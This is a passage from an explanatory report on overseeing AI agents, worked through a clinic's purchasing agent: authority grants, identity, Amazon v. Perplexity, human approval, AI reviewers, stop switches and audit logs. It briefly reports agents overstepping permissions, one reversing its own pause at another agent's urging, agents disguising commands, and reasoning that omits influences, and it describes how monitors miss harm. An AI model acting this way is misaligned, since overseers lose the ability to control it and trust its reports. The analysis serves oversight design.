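This is one expert's judgement of government systems, and private payment networks may do better. Still, the weak rating for companies matters to the clinic because a national ID can prove who the manager is without showing that the manager may commit the clinic to a purchase. Eichholtzer proposes that each grant of authority should record the principal, the person who granted it, the actor, the permitted acts and their limits, whether the actor may act alone, the grant's validity, and whether the actor may delegate further.

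A service could check such a grant by holding the record itself, by querying an official source, or by accepting a signed credential that the agent carries. Finland's Suomi.fi service already answers live queries about whether one person may act for another person or an organisation. A signed credential works without a connection, but it then has the same problem with late revocation as the sub-agent's token. The ITU set up a group in July to work on these questions, but its reports will only be non-binding input to later standards.

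The IETF, whose engineers write many of the internet's technical standards, has not yet settled some of the basic terms. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), by an identity consultant who attended the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, describes a joint session of two working groups about whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If three hundred clinics used the same purchasing agent, the software's name would be the same at all of them, and a supplier would need the copy's identity to know which copy had misbehaved. The meeting also included an exploratory session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). Such sessions usually test whether there is enough interest to start formal work, so a finished standard for tracing delegation is probably some way off.

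### Privacy and anonymity

Flanagan worries mainly about the privacy of the people agents act for. An instruction to an agent can reveal far more than a visit to a website. Her example is a traveller who asks for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a set amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs some of this information, but nobody in the transaction needs all of it. If services all see the same agent identifier, they can combine their records into a profile of the traveller, as advertisers have done with web browsing.

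She also points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. A hotel may need proof that somebody will pay and that the agent is allowed to book, but not the guest's full history or a permanent identifier. The authorisation server could issue a different pseudonym for each service and keep the link to the real person, revealing it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. A third party harmed by the agent could then still find someone to hold responsible. However, this arrangement would concentrate the records in the server, especially if services query it before every transaction.

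How much a service should learn about whom an agent acts for depends on what the agent is doing. An agent that reads public pages can reasonably stay anonymous, as a person can. An agent that commits a company to a purchase has a weaker claim to anonymity, because the supplier needs someone to bill. Purchases by private individuals are harder to judge, because the record that settles a dispute may also reveal private information, such as an illness.

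### Amazon v. Perplexity and the power to refuse

A website may want an agent to identify itself for reasons other than accountability. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon claims that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Perplexity replied that Amazon objects because agents "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

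Amazon first relied on computer-hacking law, where precedent favored it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied this ruling to AI agents. In March 2026 a district judge did so and temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site.

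The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that it was "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon’s computers", so Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the federal hacking statute or its Californian equivalent. The product's design mattered to the ruling. The court explains, in a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the holding rests on the facts presented. A court might rule differently on an agent that logs in from its developer's own servers.

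MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. It had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to.

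Part of the amended case has survived. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December the judge narrowed the complaint but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, without deciding whether those claims are right.

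So a site can try to block an agent it detects, but the case has not yet settled whether the site's terms can require the agent to identify itself. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable for a small supplier that can't handle thousands of automated orders. It fits less well for a very large shop that earns money from advertising, because a shop that can recognise agents can exclude those that help customers skip the adverts or compare prices elsewhere.

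Technical standards can't settle this. Web Bot Auth lets any operator publish a key without asking permission, but each site still chooses which keys to accept. If services kept a register of trusted agents, as the World Bank advises, whoever ran it would have similar power. One possible compromise is to require agents to identify themselves when they make purchases, but allow dominant platforms to refuse them only on limited grounds, such as fraud or excessive traffic. Without such a limit, agents that identify themselves could be at a disadvantage against those that pass for people, and developers would have a reason to keep disguising their agents.

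### A valid identity with the wrong purpose

Knowing exactly who is acting does not establish the agent's purpose. The Computer Weekly opinion article *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract* describes an agent that reconciles accounts. When it meets an error it can't explain, it decides that data about wealthy customers might help and starts querying their profiles. Its identity is valid and its permissions technically allow each query, so it breaks no access rule. William Zhang of the World Bank compares the problem to hosting a party for teenagers, where checking who comes in does not tell the host what they will do inside.

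A login may not even prove that a person approved the action. Dominic Forrest of iProov argues that an agent with a valid passkey looks the same as its owner, and he proposes a live face check for important approvals. iProov sells face verification and so profits from this remedy, but the weakness is real wherever the agent has access to the passkey. A face check shows that a person was present and approved something, but not that they understood what they approved.

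More detailed grants can match an agent's permissions more closely to its intended task. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a grant specify in a structured form what is permitted. If the clinic had permitted only standard delivery, and both companies had described delivery in the same format, the supplier's check would have refused the urgent anaesthetic order before its agent touched the dental practice's stock.

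## Human approval, monitoring and the power to stop

If the clinic forbids its agent to request urgent delivery, the agent can't request it even when an operation depends on the anaesthetic. To allow some urgent orders and refuse others, the clinic needs a person to judge each order while there is still time to change it.

### Five forms of oversight

A person can approve an agent's plan, approve its actions one at a time, watch it work, review its results in batches, or answer its questions.

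| Form | What the person sees | When | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Before the work starts | The goal, the steps, and whether to begin |
| Approving single actions | One proposed action, often with little context | Just before it happens | That action |
| Watching live | A stream of actions and results | During the work | Whatever the agent has not yet done |
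| Reviewing a batch | Several related results together | After a unit of work | Drafts, and anything someone can reverse |
| Answering questions | A point that the agent presents as unclear | When the agent stops to ask | The choice it describes |

The manager can change the most when approving a plan, but the plan leaves out whatever the agent will decide along the way. The clinic's agent might plan to order anaesthetic from the usual supplier, and mark the order urgent only after it reads that delivery takes eight days. If the manager approved each action separately, they would see that order, though perhaps not the reason for it. Batch review works well if the agent drafts the week's orders and waits until the manager has read the list before sending any. If it has already sent them, the manager can only inspect the results.

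An approval can also come after the decision that matters, as Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents. By the time the clinic's agent asks permission to pay, the supplier may already have accepted the order. Refusing the payment then doesn't cancel the purchase, and it leaves the clinic with an unpaid bill.

Answering an agent's questions takes the least time, but this works only if the agent recognises that it should ask. The clinic's agent had no reason to ask what the supplier meant by "urgent".

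An agent may also turn to people who are not supervising it. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can hire and pay people. A preprint they discuss examined 303 tasks posted there and attributed 99 of them to automated channels. Some of the tasks involved impersonation or getting around authentication. Someone hired this way can do things the agent's own permissions prevent, so a company that limits an agent's tools should also limit its ability to hire.

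### Choosing which actions need approval

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, publishes guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests four triggers for human approval:

- high stakes, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversible effects, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment;
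- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain sum.

These triggers cover nearly everything important a purchasing agent does, since every order is a message and every payment is hard to reverse. The clinic would have to narrow them, perhaps to new suppliers, large sums and urgent orders. Even then, the manager, who can't see the dental practice, might well approve the anaesthetic order. The supplier is better placed to set a useful trigger. If its agent had to ask a member of staff before releasing reserved stock, that person would see both customers.

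IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear, without long logs. Someone reviewing a plan may need to edit it, and a company can require a written justification for a high-risk decision. If no approver is reachable, the system should refuse the action. This default blocks good orders as well as bad ones, so the clinic needs someone on call if it might run out of something overnight.

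According to a case study in the framework, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has different approval rules for different actions. It reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can last for a project. If a later command resembles a permitted one but looks suspicious, the system can ask for approval again.

The European Union's AI Act approaches oversight through what people must be able to do. Its Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some uses of AI in hiring and credit, so it probably would not cover an agent that orders gloves. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

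1. understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though exceptions may apply in policing and border control. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness, such as by the share of errors an overseer should catch.

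### Six thousand actions an hour

Suppose a purchasing service runs 200 agents for its clinics, and each takes 30 actions an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to review each action, reviewing one hour's 6,000 actions takes 50 hours. The service would need 50 people reviewing without a break.

If it sends only 2% of the actions to people, one person can review those 120 actions in exactly an hour, but would have no time to call a supplier about a doubtful order. If a proper check took five minutes, reviewing all 120 in an hour would take ten people.

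Everything then depends on how the service chooses the 2%. Let s be the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer, and h the share of those that the reviewer stops. The share of all harmful actions that the reviewer stops is:

s × h

If the service sends a random 2% of actions to a reviewer, even a perfect reviewer stops only 2% of harmful actions. If an automated check sends the reviewer 80% of the harmful actions, and the reviewer stops 90% of those, the reviewer stops 72% of all harmful actions. If the reviewer is tired and stops only 10% of the harmful actions sent, that share falls to 8%.

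IMDA suggests choosing the actions using alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated failed attempts to use a tool, and statistical methods that look for unusual sequences of actions. A small random sample can also reveal harmful actions that the alerts miss. The service might fill 100 of its 120 places with flagged actions and the other 20 at random.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

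Most of the detailed figures on how people handle an agent's requests come from Anthropic's studies of its own product, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

If 99% of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer should approve about 99% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they seem to think harder about a plan than about a single command. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, which has little to do with danger.

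Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study that tested whether people notice danger. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

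The testers stopped only 6 commands that the automated check had allowed. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, and let the other 110 through.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers remained, since those who click quickly get through more requests. Anthropic published the result to support making the automated check the default, which also lets its agent run longer without interruption. The company also gives some evidence from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have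 been doing different work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites older research on automation bias, in which people accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. People also agree with a machine more often if they see its answer before forming their own. The paper doesn't give the size of these effects, so it can't show how large the bias would be in someone who supervises an agent.

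### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions with its models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

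Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more weight on how small the increase in interruptions is. The rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of turns still ran without one.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of vigilance. Someone who approves every action can refuse at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. When that person turns on automatic approval, interruptions will probably rise even if they pay no more attention. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic could not check the conversations by hand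 because of privacy limits.

Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments. People can test software before release, which Anthropic notes makes it unusually easy to supervise, but the clinic cannot test an order this way.

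Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators should not require human approval of every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though the low catch rate among its paid testers does suggest that requiring approval of every action gives poor protection. Its studies don't show that monitoring works better, because Anthropic never tested whether people who were monitoring would catch planted dangerous actions.

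### Oversight that weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. In the clinic, a buyer who has placed no orders for a year may have forgotten that the supplier reserves stock for other customers, and so may not see why an urgent order needs a second look.

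They also describe a possible feedback loop in training. Developers often train models on people's reactions, so if a tired user's approval counts as success, a model may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve. This would make careful review harder, and the next round of approvals would be worse.

Their article is a position paper, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The fall in the testers' catch rate over a session is fairly direct evidence that attention fades. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other uses of AI, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The training loop is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns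 results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

They propose six groups of remedies. Some change the approval step. "Strategic friction" makes people think before they approve, for example by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's. "Decision design" means asking for approval less often and grouping related actions together. Other remedies change the overseer's job, through training and regular practice without AI, breaks and rotation, and assigning oversight to people who have the right expertise and don't gain from approving. That last condition would stop the clinic's manager from judging whether the clinic deserves priority over other customers, though a small clinic may have nobody else to ask.

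The remaining group, behavioural monitoring, measures how well the overseer is doing. A company can check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and IMDA recommends tracking similar figures. But a reviewer who rarely objects may be inattentive or may have an agent that makes few mistakes. Planting known errors can distinguish the two. If the purchasing service plants 20 bad orders in a month, all blocked from going out, and the reviewer stops 5, then h is about 25%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurement is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use it to judge staff. Without it, though, a company can't tell whether its approvals are a real check or a formality that leaves the nearest employee to take the blame.

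### AI reviewers

The automated check in Claude Code is a second AI model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in a person.

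An AI reviewer can check all 6,000 actions without tiring. But Anthropic found in an early test that one missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would mean 24 false alarms an hour at 6,000 actions an hour. Anthropic does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

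The reviewer is therefore another system that people have to oversee. They have to plant errors to test it, sample what it allows and decide when to change it. This takes much less work than reviewing every action, but a single blind spot in the reviewer affects every agent that relies on it. Zhu and Cai add that an AI critic is not an independent check if it sees the same misleading information as the agent. The reviewer's decision also depends on what it checks, so one that checks only whether the clinic wanted the anaesthetic would approve the urgent order.

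### Giving an agent more freedom in stages

A deployer can require approval for some of an agent's actions and change that requirement over time. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent asks for approval only at significant steps, and at the third, only at critical steps or when something fails. At the fourth, the agent works without approval and people may audit it afterwards. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, widened access to its coding agents gradually. It began with its own employees and lower-risk systems, without connections to outside tools, and later started to extend access to other agencies.

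The clinic could approve every order for the first few months, then only those that are urgent, large or from a new supplier. It can estimate how much a clean record proves. If p is the chance that an order is bad, the chance of n good orders in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives, approximately:

p = 3 / n

After 300 orders without an error, the clinic can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are bad, as long as future orders resemble past ones. But the record includes only errors that somebody noticed. If the reviewer catches a share h of bad orders, the upper limit on the error rate after n orders is 3 / (n × h). With h at 10%, the same clean record is compatible with an error rate of up to 10%. A clinic that relaxes its controls because nobody has objected may therefore be doing so because its reviewer missed errors.

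An agent's record also becomes less informative when the agent changes. IMDA suggests that updating the model or increasing the agent's autonomy may call for a full review. Zhu and Cai would expand what an agent may do only with evidence that its authority is limited, people can detect failures, and the system can recover safely. An agent could therefore qualify for more autonomy with gloves but not with anaesthetic.

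### A stop switch outside the agent's reach

A message from the manager stops the agent only if the model reads and obeys it. An agent's own decision to pause is equally unreliable. In the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent reversed such a decision because another agent sent it a message. A reliable off switch has to work through the harness, the credentials, the network or the bank. The agent must not be able to get around the switch, for example by editing the program that controls it or scheduling a task that restarts the agent.

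Ending the main program may not stop all activity, because sub-agents may run on other machines and messages may already be waiting to go out. The clinic should also revoke the agents' credentials and ask the bank to hold new payments. The switch needs protection too, because an attacker who can stop the agent can interrupt the clinic's supplies.

Overseers also have to act quickly. The 200 agents together take 100 actions a minute, so a ten-minute delay allows another 1,000. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not prove effective control. Someone has to notice the problem in time to press it, and in AISI's tests noticing took up to three days.

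IMDA matches the response to the seriousness of an alert. A minor one can wait for a scheduled review. A more serious one may require a temporary halt until someone has assessed it, and a catastrophic failure may justify termination and a switch to a fallback. A deployer can add milder steps before a full halt:

| Step | What changes | When the clinic might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | The harness limits actions per hour | The agent is placing more orders than usual, perhaps for a good reason |
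| Restrict | The agent loses one tool but can still read and draft | Some payments look wrong |
| Pause | The harness holds the next action and keeps the agent's progress | A clerk needs time to investigate |
| Terminate | The program ends, and the clinic revokes its credentials and orders by hand | An attacker may control the agent |

Mild steps make it easier to act on a weak signal. A manager who can only shut down all ordering will probably hesitate over one strange invoice, but one who can hold payments for an hour may do so. The final step, shutting down all ordering, works only if the staff still know how to order by hand, which is another reason for them to practise.

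### Stopping between the order and the payment

Suppose the clinic's agent sends an order at 9:00 and the supplier accepts it at 9:01. The manager stops the agent at 9:02, a minute before it would have paid. The supplier has now set aside stock for the clinic. The clinic may owe the money, but nobody is preparing to pay it. Whether the clinic can still cancel depends on the supplier.

Restarting the agent can make things worse. If it has lost its record of the morning, it will see that stock is low and order again. If the manager had stopped it a minute later, the payment instruction might have reached the bank before the agent received confirmation, and the restarted agent might pay twice. To prevent this, the harness should record each step outside the agent before carrying it out. Each order and payment should also have a unique reference, so that the supplier and the bank can recognise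 and refuse a repeated request. A clerk can then use the reference to ask what happened to the order.

The safe state for a system depends on its task. A machine tool may be safe when it stops moving, but a clinic whose ordering agent has stopped will eventually run out of anaesthetic. For the clinic, a safe state might mean that the agent places no new orders, a clerk has a list of open orders and handles payments, and a separate alarm still warns of low stock.

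The best time to stop also depends on the reason. If the manager is worried about too many orders, the agent should finish paying for those the supplier has accepted and place no more. If the manager suspects that the supplier's bank account is false, the agent should not finish the payment. The clinic therefore needs two controls, one that lets the agent complete its open transactions and another that stops everything at once.

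## Reconstructing what happened, repairing it and telling those affected

After the clinic stops its agent, the clerk who takes over has to find out what the agent has already ordered and paid for. The next morning, the dental practice needs much the same information and the name of whoever allowed it. Both depend on an audit trail, a protected record that lets people reconstruct what an agent did and on what authority.

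### What the record must contain

In simplified form, the clinic's entry for the anaesthetic might look like this:

```
request:    manager, Monday 8:30, "keep anaesthetic in stock"
authority:  grant 117, up to 2,000 euros, listed suppliers
model:      name, exact version, standing instructions
read:       supplier's reply, "delivery in eight days"
tool call:  place_order(40 boxes, priority = urgent)
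result:     accepted, delivery tomorrow
approval:   none required
```

An investigator needs the grant number to tell whether the agent exceeded its authority, and the exact version to rerun the model that acted. A tool call recorded without its result could be a failed attempt. "None required" is more useful than a blank because it shows that the clinic's rules let the order through and that nobody skipped a check.

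People often leave out what the agent read, although here the eight-day delivery time it had read explains the urgent order. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 recorded failures of multi-agent systems and concluded that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, once the Act's high-risk rules apply. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists exact fields, such as the database searched and the people who verified a match, only for certain biometric systems. Under other articles, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum covers the 81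 days that passed before Philadelphia's police heard about the false tip, but not the seven months before Anthropic found its January intrusion. Like the Act's rule on human oversight, these rules probably don't cover the clinic's purchasing agent.

A full record is also a risk, since it may contain patients' names, prices and passwords. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, participants in a NIST workshop raised the tension between keeping prompts and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The clinic can reduce the risk by storing sensitive contents separately, with tighter access, and keeping only a fingerprint of them in the main log.

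### Making changes visible with a hash chain

SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or could only report that they had found no sign of it. A hash chain gives a log something close to proof. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short number. Changing one letter produces an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The log stores a hash with each entry, calculated from the entry itself and the hash before it:

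h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Suppose entry 3 is the urgent order, and someone at the clinic later changes "urgent" to "standard". The hash of entry 3 no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it, because each depends on the one before. Deleting an entry from the middle has the same effect.

But the clinic controls the whole log, so it could change entry 3 and recalculate every hash that follows. To prevent this, it has to give the latest hash to someone outside, such as the bank, every hour. The bank can't read the log from the hash, only confirm later that the log the clinic produces leads to the same hash.

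This proves that an entry was altered, but not that it was true when the harness wrote it. If the agent recorded a false reason for the order, the chain preserves it. It also doesn't prove that the log is complete. An action that the harness never recorded leaves no gap, and the clinic can still drop entries written since the last hourly deposit. Completeness depends on the access limits around the agent. If every payment has to pass through a program that writes the entry first, the agent can't pay without leaving a record.

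### The receiver's log and the agent's own explanation

An opinion article in TechRadar advises companies to treat an agent's account of what it did as a claim to be checked, and to rely on the log of the system that received its requests, which the agent normally can't write to. In transcripts at OpenAI, by contrast, investigators found that agents had disguised some of their commands.

The receiving organisation also has an interest in what the record shows. A supplier that gave away reserved stock, for example, would prefer a record in which the clinic claimed an emergency. Its log also shows only what arrived, not why the agent sent it. The strongest evidence is agreement between two logs whose owners would benefit from different accounts of what happened.

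A model's written reasoning may not supply the missing motive. The model produces that text in the same way as any other output, and the text can leave out what influenced the action. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the answer Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. That model is old now, and later ones may do better, but the experiment shows that an investigator can't assume the reasoning is complete.

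Stated reasoning is still a good lead. To test it, the clinic could rerun the agent many times from the same point with one detail changed, such as delivery in one day instead of eight, and see whether it still marks the order urgent. A single rerun would not be enough because, as participants in a NIST workshop noted, AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions. This also makes an incident hard to reproduce, which ExecutiveGov lists among the main obstacles to forensic work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* and its report on the workshop cover the official work on such investigations.

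### Three logs of one purchase

Suppose the clinic, the supplier and the bank compare their records of the anaesthetic.

| | Clinic | Supplier | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | One, resent as urgent | Two, one standard and one emergency | No record |
| Time of the urgent order | 9:04 | 9:01 | No record |
| Reason for priority | Stock would run out | Patient at risk | No record |
| Payment | One, for the whole purchase | One received, one overdue | One, at 9:05 |

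Nobody has falsified anything. The clinic's agent meant its second message to replace the first, but the supplier's system opened a new order for it. The supplier's clock runs at least three minutes behind. The supplier's software also replaced "urgent" with its own category for patients at risk and didn't keep the original word.

A shared transaction identifier would show how many purchases there were. The clinic's harness would create a number, say T-481, and put it on both messages and the payment. The supplier could then see that the second message amended the first, and the bank's payment would match the right order. Each message would still need its own reference so the supplier could tell an amendment from a repeat.

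Signed receipts would settle what each side sent and accepted. The clinic signs its order, and the supplier returns a signed statement:

```
transaction:  T-481
order:        hash of the order as received
accepted as:  emergency, patient at risk
time:         9:01
```

The clinic can't later deny that it wrote "urgent", and the supplier can't deny that it accepted the order as an emergency. Because the receipt contains the order's hash, the supplier must have produced the receipt after the clinic wrote the order, whatever the two clocks show. If the payment instruction includes the receipt's hash, the instruction must have been written after the receipt.

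A receipt could have exposed the misunderstanding in time if the clinic's harness had refused to pay when the accepted category differed from the one it requested, but no receipt can settle what "urgent" should have meant. The dental practice doesn't appear in these messages because the supplier moved its stock internally. The practice would benefit only if the supplier logged the move under T-481 and printed that number on the late delivery notice.

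### How well failures can be traced

Even when logs are accurate and complete, someone still has to work out which step caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this. They built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems answering practical questions. They count a step as decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have made the task succeed. If several steps qualify, the model must identify the earliest.

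Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the labels and were unsure of 15 to 30% of their own. A model that read each whole log at once named the right agent 53.5% of the time. A model that read step by step was best at finding the decisive step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with an average of about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 steps or more, every method scored close to zero. The methods did better across many failures of one system, where all of them identified the agent that erred most often. That helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it doesn't help a dental practice find out what caused a single loss.

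Accuracy has since improved a good deal.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best 2025 results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, generated systems, August 2026 | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built system, August 2026 | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, complete records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

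The August results come from Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their system maps which later steps reused earlier work, then traces the error backwards and checks each link against the log. Much of the gain, however, came from using a newer model and from grouping consecutive steps by the same agent. Given only the raw log, the newer model, Claude Opus 5, found the right step in 46.4% of the generated cases. For two weaker models, the grouping more than doubled accuracy, from about 20% to between 45 and 48%. Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of their answers on the generated systems fell within three steps of the right one, but those logs have at most ten steps, so this is not a very demanding test.

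Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant dataset covers 220 failures and records each agent's inputs, instructions and tools as well as its outputs. The results in the table assume that the investigator also knows the right answer to the task. Adding the inputs, instructions and tools to the logs raised accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 17% to 30%, which is the best evidence so far that fuller logs make failures easier to trace.

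Who&When and TraceElephant define blame differently. If a later agent was responsible for catching an error and missed it, Chen and colleagues blame the missed check in TraceElephant, because the system could have recovered until then. For example, if the clinic's agent wrongly claimed an emergency and the supplier's agent was supposed to verify such claims but missed the error, Who&When would blame the clinic's agent, while TraceElephant would blame the supplier's. A court or an arbitrator can't leave the choice between these definitions to software.

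In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether many failures have a single step to blame. In their tests, a rule that always blames the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96% of the time. Most of the failures they collected from simulated airline and shop agents were omissions, in which the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the convention is to label the point where it gave up. When they replayed 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) had a step after which success was no longer possible. On those 66, blaming the last step did little better than chance. Several published methods still clearly outperform such simple rules.

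Researchers can also get reliable labels by planting the errors themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the cases in which the outcome changed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution on Who&When Pro's single-agent runs nearly saturated, meaning that scores are close to the maximum. Those scores may not carry over to real incidents, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

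Even finding out that something went wrong is hard. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model to judge whether runs had succeeded, and its scores distinguished failures from successes no better than chance, because a failed run can end with the same polite message as a successful one. All these studies count only failures to complete the user's task, so they would not have counted the anaesthetic order.

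### Undoing, compensating and forgetting

Some actions are truly reversible. The clinic can delete an unsent draft or restore yesterday's version of a file, and nothing remains of the mistake. Once an action has reached another organisation, repair usually means a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one. Database engineers have planned for this since 1987, when Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described "sagas". A saga pairs each step T of a long transaction with a compensating step C. If the transaction fails after three steps, the system runs the compensations in reverse:

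T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

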